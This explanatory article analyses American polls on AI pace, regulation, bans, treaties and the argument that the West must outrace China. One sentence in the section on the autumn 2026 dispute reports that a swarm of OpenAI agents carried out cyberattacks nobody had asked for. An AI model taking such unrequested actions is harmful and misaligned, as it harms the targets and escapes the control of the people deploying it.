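# Public opinion on international AI governance and on the argument that the West must outrace China

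## The arms-race argument and the questions that test it

The arms-race argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is that Western states must not slow AI development, and should speed it up, because China would otherwise take the lead. Politicians and technology companies, above all in the United States, use it to oppose both strict rules at home and international AI governance. International AI governance means rules, bodies or agreements on AI that involve more than one state, whether or not they are binding. Pollsters have tested how far ordinary people accept the arms-race argument. They have mostly polled Americans, and a finding about "the public" usually holds for one country, one date and one wording of the question.

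### Five premises and a conclusion

In speeches the argument often shrinks to a slogan. Written out, it has five premises:

1. Leading in AI matters greatly.
2. China is a close rival in a race for that lead.
3. Slowing down would cost the West, which in practice means the United States, the lead.
4. Losing the lead is worse than the dangers of speed.
5. No agreement would restrain China too.

The conclusion of the arms-race argument is that Western states should press ahead and keep regulation light. Someone who thinks that China is years behind, or that a treaty would hold both sides back, can support a slowdown without expecting China to overtake the West.

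President Donald Trump has argued both that leading in AI is valuable and that slowing down would be harmful. In May 2026 he called off an executive order on AI hours before the signing ceremony, saying that the country was leading China and "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way", according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026). When a reporter asked him in September whether the industry should slow down, he answered that "whoever wins AI wins". AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that remark and one from Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who accepted "some guardrails" but called losing the edge over China a threat to national security. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, told a summit in New Delhi that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried a year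 earlier to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity", according to the *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

Companies also make this case. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri quotes OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, warning the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the passage containing his remark as evidence of how widely the race story has spread.

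The argument for outracing China starts from the idea that whoever builds the most powerful AI systems will also set the terms on which others live with them. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, argues in a paper on two scenarios for 2028 that democracies must lead because the leading political systems can shape the rules and norms for AI. It adds that democracies already have a large advantage in computing power and would be foolish to squander it. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of the argument that is harder to dismiss as reckless. He argued that a country well ahead can give up some months of its lead to make its systems controllable, while a country level with its rival cannot. He also feared that superintelligence, AI that would surpass people at nearly all mental tasks, could make a dictatorship permanent.

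Another problem is that if the United States pauses and China does not, the dangerous systems will still be built elsewhere. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote that a ban on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had just announced a superintelligence plan backed by more than $53 billion. Some people who want regulation agree. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, that the objection "if we slow ourselves down, China will just jump ahead" was "absolutely correct".

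### What critics answer

Critics of premise 1 doubt that a lead would last or matter much. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Others expect espionage to eliminate any advantage. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence.

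The most direct challenge to premise 2 is the claim that Americans largely made up the race. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese dash for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They find that China does not obviously talk or behave in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, though they add that it may feel compelled to try if Americans keep saying that it is. This claim covers only the race for superintelligence. China can still be a close competitor in ordinary AI products, and the shrinking gap that Abiri cites to argue that the prize is small is also good evidence that it is one.

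On premise 3, the downside of slowing, Abiri replies that well-designed rules often speed companies up by removing uncertainty about liability. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that if companies coordinate a slowdown, it need not sacrifice the American lead, because no single developer falls behind. This works only if enough developers take part, or if the lead is long enough for the US to lose some of it and stay ahead.

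Premise 4 compares the danger of losing the lead with the dangers of speed, of which Rendall and colleagues identify three. The United States might lose the race anyway. The race might start a war, since states that fear a rival's decisive advantage have sometimes struck first. And the winner might fail to control the AI it had built, in which case it would no longer matter which country had won.

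The critics are least confident on premise 5. Rendall and colleagues leave open whether anyone could verify an agreement with China and whether states would accept the monitoring. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on ordinary hardware. They are more hopeful about shared safety research, because no state gains when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States similarly gave the Soviet Union information about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

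A more formal reply takes on the idea that each state does best by racing whatever the other one does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states, each of which either races or pauses. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins it runs a 15% risk of a catastrophe that ruins both. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W, where W runs from 0 (losing costs nothing) to 1 (winner takes all). Loss of control costs C, which can be larger than 1. If the rival pauses, a state does at least as well by pausing too once

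C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1

Here s is the chance that a winner who raced avoids catastrophe (0.85), and q is the state's chance of losing when both sides behave alike. B, the boost from racing, equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

For two evenly matched states (q = 0.5) with a winner-takes-all prize and low uncertainty (σ = 0.1), the threshold is about 1.6, so a joint pause is stable if both judge losing control to be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Pausing while the rival races is much harder to justify, because the companion formula requires a C of about 8.9. Between these two thresholds, both states prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears being the only one to stop, so the outcome depends on trust. If the loser keeps 30% of the prize, the lower threshold falls to about 0.8.

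The model turns a supposed law of international politics into a question about beliefs, because whether a state clears the thresholds depends on how bad its government *thinks* a loss of control would be. It does not show that a moratorium is likely, and Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for one "currently appears limited". They model the contest as a game in which two players each move once, and for some parameter values the state that is behind keeps racing while the leader pauses. Two of the seven researchers also work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

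Polls can show how much political room a government has, and whether leaders who say the public demands a race are describing their voters correctly. They can also measure whether people accept an argument, but not whether the argument is true. Even if nine in ten Americans thought China was years behind, China might still be level with the United States, and majority support for a treaty would not show whether inspectors could find a hidden data centre.

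### International rules, existing and proposed

Governments have already built some international AI governance, most of it non-binding. The strongest agreement is the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. It binds the states that ratify it, but it leaves out national defence, lets states exempt activities that protect national security, and provides no international inspectors or penalties. Twenty-eight countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at a British summit in November 2023. They acknowledged catastrophic risks from the most advanced systems but took on no obligations. A network of national AI safety institutes followed in 2024.

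Two proposals, neither of them a treaty, go further. In September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, more than two hundred prominent figures called on governments to agree by the end of 2026 on "red lines", uses and behaviours of AI that no state should permit. A month later the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can keep it safe and under control, and until the public strongly supports developing it.

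Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, have proposed an enforceable treaty, meaning a binding agreement between states with inspection and consequences for breaking it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out a deal to halt work on superintelligence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* shows what the legal language might look like. It defines superintelligence as any AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Its signatories would assume that anyone who breaks the treaty's limits without permission from a new international body is trying to build superintelligence. Pollsters often fail to distinguish enforceable treaties from milder plans, but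 a respondent who favours "international cooperation on AI" does not necessarily support a treaty of this kind.

Agreements between Washington and Beijing fall short of either kind of text. In May, *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026), an article on an advocacy site friendly to the president, reported that Trump and President Xi Jinping had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails". Xi's state visit in September produced a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

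### The dispute over slowing down in autumn 2026

That visit came during an argument that had pushed AI to the front of American politics. On 12 September Amodei published his essay, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, having companies in democracies coordinate with each other, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed with him.

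Trump refused the next day. He blamed "negative forces" for the warnings and said he wanted to keep the lead over China. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries instead called for action to slow development. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged that neither major legislation nor global cooperation was likely before a serious accident. Some critics distrusted Amodei more than his message. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the commercial race and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

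On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on what the White House called super intelligence. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." By 2 October, despite the progress at the summit, Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

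The two camps agree on more than their dispute suggests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asks Congress for speed limits on AI that improves itself, but rejects a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Many survey respondents may also want both slower AI development and a lead for democracies, so it is risky to sort them into supporters and opponents of "the race".

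### Four ways to reject the race

Headlines about the public rejecting the race can be based on any of four attitudes, each of which leaves a different part of the argument unchallenged.

Wanting AI to develop more slowly does not by itself contradict any of the five premises, because people are usually asked about pace without any mention of China or the downsides of slowing down. People who give national leadership little weight do contradict premise 1. Those who would choose safety even if it meant losing the lead deny that losing it is worse than the dangers of speed. Those who prefer a binding agreement to a race normally think it at least possible that China would keep its word.

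Suppose Dana, a nurse in Ohio, tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast, but also that it is very important for the United States to stay ahead of China. She would reject safety rules that let China overtake, but would gladly support a treaty that slowed both countries equally. One newspaper could report that Dana rejects the race and another that she backs it, and both could quote her accurately. Suppose also that her neighbour thinks national leadership in AI is a vanity project, finds the present pace about right, and considers treaties with China worthless. He doesn't care about winning the race, but his views don't support a campaign for slower AI either.

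After an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told a reporter she could not see why Americans had to say, "Well, they're doing it, so we have to do it" (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). She clearly dislikes the arms-race argument, but her remark does not show whether she would accept a Chinese lead, or whether she thinks a more humane policy would result in one. A pollster would have to ask her those questions directly.

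### How to read the surveys

The way a question is asked makes a large difference to the answers. A forced-choice question makes respondents pick one of two stated positions, even if they have no firm opinion. A trade-off question is a forced choice that states the downside of each option, such as safety rules that mean falling behind China. This format comes closest to testing the arms-race argument, provided it describes both downsides fairly. A choice between "strong safety rules" and "letting China win" can produce different results from one between "delays and red tape" and "keeping America first". Shifts in answers caused by wording or by information given beforehand are called framing effects. To find out which part of a proposal people care about, researchers can run a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between packages whose features vary at random. If support drops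 whenever a package lacks inspections, respondents care about inspections.

Results also depend on who answers. A probability panel selects its members at random, so nearly everyone in the population has a known chance of being chosen. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, and the pollster weights their answers to match the population in age, sex, education and often past vote. Weighting cannot correct for differences that nobody measured. For example, people who sign up for online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education, which could shift results on AI.

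Pollsters usually publish a margin of error, which describes how far chance alone could move a result. For a simple random sample of n people and an answer near 50%, the usual 95% margin is 0.98 divided by the square root of n. With 1,007 respondents, that gives about 3.1 percentage points, but the AI Policy Institute reported 4.2 points for its June 2026 survey of 1,007 people. The larger figure better reflects the survey's uncertainty, because weighting makes some respondents count for more than others, which reduces precision. Solving the formula for n gives (0.98 / 0.042)², or about 544, so the survey is about as precise as a simple random sample of that size.

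The loss of precision is more serious when a newspaper splits the sample by party. Suppose 340 of the respondents are Republicans. The simple formula gives them a margin of 5.3 points. If weighting reduces this group's precision as much as the whole sample's, the 340 give only as much precision as about 185 unweighted respondents, and the margin widens to 7.2. A reported 50% among Republicans is then compatible with anything from 43% to 57%. The margin for the gap between Republicans and an equally large group of Democrats is about 10 points, so an eight-point difference could easily be noise.

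These margins cover only random error. For an opt-in panel, even the corrected margin is valid only if weighting has made the volunteers representative, and a larger sample does not fix a badly worded question. A two-point change between polls by different firms therefore means very little, but a thirty-point majority is much harder to attribute to these errors if it appears in both probability and opt-in panels and under several wordings.

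## The wish for slower AI when China is not mentioned

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. The Associated Press and NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from NORC's probability panel in late September 2026, and 64% said "too fast" while 8% said "too slow", with a margin of error of 2.9 points (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that another 27% thought the pace was "about right". The question was about the pace of AI in the United States and named no rival country, so the answers show what people want when the survey doesn't raise the argument that a slowdown could let China take the lead.

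### From "too fast" to a ban

People who say AI is developing "too fast" are judging its pace, and may not want the government to do anything about it. People who say "slow down" want a change, but haven't said who should make it or how big it should be. "Pause until safe" means a halt that ends when developers meet a condition. Its length depends on the condition, since an evaluation might take months and a proof of safety might never come. A ban makes development illegal, either indefinitely or for a time. A temporary ban that lifts once researchers have shown new systems to be safe is a legally enforced pause.

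For Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, pollsters gave adults four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent chose to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% chose slowing down. The other 23% picked one of the two remaining options or gave no answer. More than three-quarters therefore wanted companies to slow down or stop, but most of them preferred slowing down. CBS News summed up its own poll that month similarly in the headline of *Will AI harm humans?*, writing that Americans "want to slow development but not stop it".

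In Quinnipiac's poll, 77% favored slowing or stopping, well above the 64% who said "too fast" in AP-NORC's poll, although the two were only days apart. One possible reason is that Quinnipiac asked what companies should do, and 74% of its respondents had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. Someone who thinks AI's general pace is about right may still want those companies to be more careful.

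People are also more willing to accept slower AI development as a side effect of something else they want than to ask for it directly. When Quinnipiac asked about making companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86% were in favour and 9% against.

The 2025 Axios Harris poll also mentioned a drawback of going slowly. Axios' *Americans to business* reports that 77% wanted companies to take their time with AI and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs. The other 23% preferred speed, even if it led to mistakes. The two shares add up to 100%, so the result includes no one without an opinion. The wording also links slowness to success and speed to error, which left no good answer for respondents who doubt that slower companies make fewer mistakes. Delayed breakthroughs are a milder drawback than a Chinese lead, which Fox News put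 to voters that December in a poll covered by Balara (2025) in *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

Support for regulation differs from support for slowing AI. *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (Political Wire, 2026) reports an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters said the Trump administration and Congress take the risks of AI too lightly, and most wanted new regulations. In a spring survey of 1,099 adult citizens by YouGov (2026), 48% wanted AI "much more regulated" and 27% "somewhat more", while 4% wanted less regulation. A voter could favor regulation because they want labels on deepfakes and liability for chatbots that encourage self-harm, yet be content with the speed of research.

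### Agreement between pollsters

Polls other than AP-NORC's also find that most respondents think AI is moving too fast. In a Fox News poll from around the start of February 2026, six in ten registered voters said AI was moving too quickly, three in ten said the pace was right and 6% said it was too slow (Fox News, *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*). Fox asked about the *use* of AI, so respondents may have thought more of chatbots in schools than of laboratory research. In the Economist/YouGov poll of 29 May to 1 June, 65% chose "too quickly", 22% chose "about the right pace" and 1% chose "too slowly" (YouGov, 2026).

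AP-NORC's 64% and YouGov's 65% are close partly by accident, because 12% of YouGov's respondents chose none of its three answers, while AP-NORC's answers add up to 99%. Among people who did choose, about 74% of YouGov's respondents said "too quickly", against 65% of AP-NORC's. Both are clear majorities, and the nine-point difference gives an idea of how much two competent polls on the same subject can differ.

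All three polls found a majority for slower AI. Fox and YouGov did their interviews months before Amodei called for a slower pace in autumn 2026 and Trump refused, so that dispute did not create the wish for slower AI, though it may have divided the parties. In the YouGov poll, 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents said "too quickly". In late September, AP-NORC's figures were 76% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans, a gap of 22 points. Matt Levendusky, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the "relative lack of partisan polarization on AI" striking in a release from the Annenberg Public Policy Center. That description fits the May figures better than the September ones.

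Republicans may have moved towards Trump's position after he stated it so plainly. The evidence is thin because the two polls used different panels and different questions. AP-NORC's published margin of error implies that its sample is about as precise as 1,140 unweighted respondents. If a third of them are Republicans, the 54% figure for Republicans has a margin of error of about five points. Sampling error in that poll alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap with YouGov's 66%, but YouGov's figure has its own error, and the difference in wording could easily explain the rest. Even if Republicans did shift, more than half of them still said "too fast".

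Opinion also varies by age and sex. In the Fox poll, women were more likely than men to say that AI was moving too quickly, and people over 65 were more likely to say so than people under 30. In the YouGov poll, 28% of adults under 45 thought the pace about right, compared with 18% of older adults. The preference for slower AI does not always rise steadily with age. In the Axios Harris poll, 91% of baby boomers preferred slow development, compared with 63% of millennials and 74% of Generation Z, the youngest group.

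### How the alternative changes support for a ban

In polls, between about a fifth and almost two-thirds of Americans have supported stopping AI development. Much of that variation comes from differences in the other answers respondents could choose.

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaigning group, found support at the high end of the range in a survey it ran in autumn 2025. Just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. These shares total well over 100%, so more than a third of respondents must have backed both, although one policy halts development and the other lets it continue. They could do so because they rated each proposal separately and did not have to say which they preferred.

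The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), using Cint's opt-in web panels. It weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 presidential vote, and gave less weight to respondents who failed attention checks.

Three of its questions were forced choices between two of the following policies. With no regulation, AI producers face no new requirements, and users carry all responsibility for illegal activity. With regulatory guardrails, companies must build safety measures into their most advanced models, including protection against bioweapons and against AI that evades human control. With a ban, building anything more powerful than existing systems becomes illegal "for the time being", until further research proves that such systems would be safe. The AI Policy Institute's *AI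 Toplines* (2026) has the results by party:

| Choice offered | All voters | Democrats | Republicans | Not sure (all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 82% to 7% | 77% to 9% | 14% |
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 73% to 11% | 56% to 24% | 19% |
| Temporary ban or guardrails | 21% to 66% | 26% to 64% | 18% to 69% | 13% |

Voters preferred a ban on more powerful AI to no regulation by a wide margin, with 63% choosing the ban. They preferred guardrails to a ban by a similar margin, with 21% choosing the ban. If the same voters answered both questions, at least two-thirds of those who chose the ban over no regulation dropped it when guardrails were an option. Campaigners and lobbyists could therefore truthfully report very different levels of support for a ban. The institute thinks voters were rejecting an unregulated industry more than they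 were calling for prohibition.

A second set of questions in the survey, about local data centres, supports that reading. Fifty-seven percent of respondents would ban new data centres from their community if the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules. Support for the identically worded ban was only 38% when the alternative was data centres with guardrails.

Eighty-two percent of the institute's respondents also agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, a statement they could endorse without giving anything up. That position is close to a conditional ban, yet only about a fifth preferred a conditional ban to guardrails when asked to choose.

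Another weakness of such statements is that some people tend to agree with whatever they read. The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, described in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), allows a rough measurement of this tendency. Between May and July 2023, it asked 1,099 American adults to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" scored 4.90 on average, and the opposite statement, which began "I oppose", scored 3.40. If respondents had been perfectly consistent, the second score would have been 8 − 4.90 = 3.10. This small discrepancy suggests that the tendency to agree inflates such results a little but does not produce them.

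In the AIMS survey, too, a ban got nearly as much support as a slowdown when people rated each separately. Banning the development of AI "smarter than humans" scored 4.66, a quarter of a point below regulation that slows development and above the scale's midpoint of 4. Bullock and colleagues found that perceived danger predicted support for both better than anything else they measured. After adjusting for demographics and trust, they found that people who were one standard deviation more worried about harm from AI scored about half a standard deviation higher on support for slowing down. People who trusted AI companies more tended to support a slowdown less. These correlations come from a single point in time, so they cannot show whether reducing people's fears would change their views on the pace of development.

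### How far to trust the institute's figures

An advocacy group's poll of an opt-in panel can be biased by its sample or its questions. The institute reports that it paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions in 2023 and that the results were similar. This is a limited check on the sample, because YouGov also uses an opt-in panel, and two sets of volunteers can share the same bias.

Random samples are a better test. About eight in ten of AP-NORC's respondents called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, and 84% of the institute's voters wanted Congress to address the risk of losing control. In a May Fox News poll of voters drawn at random from registration files, 40% considered AI regulation extremely urgent and 37% very urgent (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). These polls asked different questions,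 so they confirm only that large majorities want oversight. The nearest check on the ban is Quinnipiac's 30% for stopping, which falls between the institute's 21% and 63% but closer to 21%, roughly as expected given that Quinnipiac's question also offered slowing down.

The wording raises more doubts than the sample. The institute says it paired each option in its forced-choice questions with the strongest objection to that option, but the three questions in the table include no objection to guardrails, such as expense, delay or foreign competition. They do, however, describe no regulation as letting AI producers escape responsibility. Where the institute included arguments against oversight, the majorities were smaller. Formal safety review beat light-touch oversight by 68% to 20% in a question that mentioned red tape and slower innovation. Government testing for national security risks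 won by 59% to 23% in a question that included critics' arguments, and 55% supported shared standards with other countries in a question that mentioned competition from China.

Rutgers University got a similar result in August 2026 with a question that included an argument for minimal regulation. In *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), 59% said AI should be strictly regulated because of its potential risks, and 25% preferred minimal regulation "to promote innovation". Regulation led by 34 points, compared with 70 points (78% to 8%) in the institute's guardrails question. These results suggest that regulation leads under every wording so far, and that the guardrails result is close to the most favourable a pollster can get.

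The institute's report also understates the differences between the parties, calling them "negligible" and putting the widest gap in the survey at 11 points, on export controls. Its own topline results show a gap of 17 points. When asked to choose between a ban and no regulation, 73% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans chose the ban. The gap on guardrails was small.

### Whether the wish has grown since 2023

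In the 2023 AIMS survey, 49% of respondents said AI development was too fast, 15 points below the 64% in AP-NORC's survey three years later. The gap is too large to be due to chance, since its margin of error is only about four points, but it may not reflect a change in opinion. AIMS recruited volunteers from several commercial panels to match census quotas, while AP-NORC used a random panel, and the two surveys asked different questions.

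Another pair of polls would suggest a fall of six points instead. In August 2023, 72% of voters told YouGov, in a survey for the AI Policy Institute, that they preferred slowing AI down. In March 2026, 66% of Americans agreed in an Ipsos poll that AI development needs to slow down. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, compiled both results in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026). The two 2023 figures, 49% and 72%, come from surveys only weeks apart and differ by more than the supposed rise since then. Comparing the "too fast" results from 2023 and 2026 therefore cannot establish a trend.

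Polls that repeat the same question give better evidence, but none of them directly measures the wish for slower AI. Semafor reports that in surveys by Bentley University and Gallup, the share of adults who say AI does more harm than good has risen from 31% in 2025 to nearly four in ten now, after two years of improving attitudes. The share who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27% over the same year, but Gallup (2026) notes that it is still somewhat higher than in 2023 and 2024. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share who think the government is not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026.

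These series suggest that opinion of AI has worsened since 2025, but that concern has not risen steadily since ChatGPT appeared. After the warnings of September 2026, 53% told Quinnipiac that they expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same as in March. This was the only question that Quinnipiac asked both before and after the warnings.

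## How much Americans value leading in AI, and who they think is ahead

Polls about the pace of AI don't test the first two premises of the arms-race argument. Premise 1, that leading in AI matters greatly, involves attitudes that people can hold separately. They may value American leadership for the jobs and influence it brings without being alarmed by a Chinese lead, or they may dread a Chinese lead but not mind if Britain or Japan came first. People with either view may still be unwilling to accept higher taxes, lost trade or greater danger for the sake of American leadership. Whether people accept premise 2, that China is a close rival in a race, depends partly on which country they think is ahead now.

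### The value of being first

The best recent measure is Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults from a probability panel in late June. Forty-three percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too important or not important at all. Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) splits the 43% into 22% who chose "extremely" and 21% who chose "very". About three-quarters of Americans therefore consider leading at least somewhat important, but fewer than half go as far as premise 1 does.

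Opinions differed most by age. Among adults under 30, 26% called leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 37% of those aged 30 to 49, 51% of those aged 50 to 64 and 56% of those 65 and older. A larger share of the under-30s, 36%, gave it little or no importance. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important, by 54% to 34% (both groups include people who lean towards the party). Men valued leadership more than women did, and graduates more than people without a degree.

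An earlier survey seems to show far more enthusiasm. In March and April 2025, RAND, an American policy research institute, asked 2,000 adults how important it was that the United States lead the world in AI development and use. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 72% gave a score of 6 or higher out of 10, and 37% gave a 10.

The two surveys need not conflict, because their headline figures count different answers. RAND's 72% counts scores of 6 and above on a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest), so it includes people just one step above the midpoint. Many people who chose 6 or 7 would probably have told Pew "somewhat important", an answer that Pew's 43% leaves out. Adding it brings the Pew figure to 77%, close to RAND's. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*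 (2025) also gives the share for every score, and the 9s and 10s add up to 44%, close to Pew's 43%.

The second match is less certain than it looks, because nobody knows which number on such a scale corresponds to "very important". If "very important" starts at 8, RAND's figure is 56%, and the two surveys differ by 13 points. Enthusiasm might have fallen in the fifteen months between them, or people might give higher ratings on a numeric scale than on a verbal one. The surveys are compatible, but they don't establish that opinion stayed the same.

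Results in other polls also depend on how important respondents must rate a goal to be counted. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey, 79% of adults called it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll about what the government should treat as important, slightly fewer than half rated competing with China extremely or very important, far below the share who said the same of keeping AI under human control (reported by Ortutay and Sanders).

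In RAND's survey, most respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI above the midpoint of the scale, but 63% gave it a lower score than the one that meant "critical", and nobody had to weigh leadership against anything else. These scores support a weaker conclusion than RAND's, which was "a resounding yes" to whether the public shares the White House's view of AI as a contest that America must win.

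### Fear of a Chinese lead

RAND also asked how concerned people would be if China were the world leader in AI. The totals were almost the same as for American leadership, with 72% of respondents choosing 6 or higher and 38% choosing 10. But many respondents must have cared noticeably more about one issue than the other, because Sargent and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.56 between the two ratings. This means that differences in one rating account for about 31% of the variation in the other.

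After adjusting for sex, education and age, RAND found that people who said they knew more about AI applications rated American leadership in AI as more important, but were not clearly more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that people value American leadership mostly because they want to seize the opportunities of a new technology, and that their worry about Chinese leadership comes from a broader rivalry with China. This is plausible, but self-rated familiarity is a rough measure, and the survey did not ask people for their reasons.

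A competitive outlook did not rule out cooperation. When naming an institution they would trust to run advanced AI, RAND's respondents tended to prefer partnerships, including multinational ones. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes a 2018 survey in which support for more military AI investment had almost no correlation (−0.05) with support for cooperating with China.

Estimates of how many Americans fear a Chinese lead vary with the wording of the question. TechNet, a lobby group for technology companies, surveyed 1,978 registered voters in November 2025 for its *National Tracking Poll* (2025), and 69% said they would be concerned if "adversaries like China" were winning. Calling China an adversary encourages respondents to be concerned. Verasight's *A majority worry about other nations winning the AI race* (2025) reports a summer 2025 poll of 1,509 people that asked about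 "foreign nations" instead. The majority in its title is the roughly 60% who were at least somewhat concerned. Only 33% were very or extremely concerned, slightly more than the 30% who were not concerned at all, and 11% said they were unfamiliar with the topic.

Some of the worry may be about the rivalry itself rather than who wins it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 1,330 adults on a probability panel predicted how AI would affect seven areas of life over the next ten years. Forty-three percent expected a negative effect on US-China relations, 30% were not sure, and 5% expected a positive effect, the lowest positive share for any of the seven areas. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect a negative effect (48% against 38%). The question does not show whether people who expected a negative effect feared Chinese dominance, a war or a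 trade dispute.

### What Americans would pay to stay ahead

People can say in a survey that something is important without being willing to make sacrifices for it. Chivvis, Wertheim and Schmitter-Emerson (2026) have most openly doubted that Americans would make sacrifices, in *What Americans Think About American Power Today*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. YouGov surveyed 1,500 adults for them in late November 2025. Three-quarters said that American power and influence in the world was important to them, and 9% called it unimportant. When asked what would happen to their own lives if China became more powerful than the United States, 62% did not expect to be worse off (54% expected no change and the rest expected an improvement), while 14% thought their lives would get much worse.

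Chivvis and colleagues conclude from this that the public would probably not accept large military, financial or other sacrifices to keep China in second place. The result is evidence against the idea that voters see a Chinese lead as a catastrophe. It is only indirect evidence about AI policy, because the survey asked about power in general and did not ask anyone to accept or refuse a sacrifice. People also pay for things that leave their own lives unchanged, such as foreign aid or the defence of allies, and respondents said they would view it negatively if China overtook the United States. Those who expect no personal harm today could change their minds after a military crisis or a wave of Chinese cyberattacks.

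YouGov surveyed 1,000 registered voters in early May 2026 for American Compass, a think tank that wants a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. In the survey, 61% called China a rival or an adversary, and 19% called it an ally or a potential partner (American Compass, 2026). Among Republicans, 74% called it a rival or an adversary, compared with 50% of Democrats. The Reagan Foundation's *National Defense Survey* (2025) similarly found that Americans saw China as the greatest external threat to their country.

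Seeing China as a rival did not make most voters want to race it. American Compass asked how important it was to win the AI race, and 32% said very important and 18% somewhat important. (The report's summary puts the total at 54%, but its chart and main text give 50%.) Ten percent said it was not important, 15% were not sure, and 25% chose "AI is not a 'race,' everyone benefits from technological progress". Pew offered no such answer, and 77% of its respondents rated leadership at least somewhat important. Some of the 27-point difference could come from American Compass's use of the word "winning", or from its polling registered voters instead of all adults. But it also seems likely that many people will call leadership important when a pollster asks about it, yet choose a less competitive answer if one is offered.

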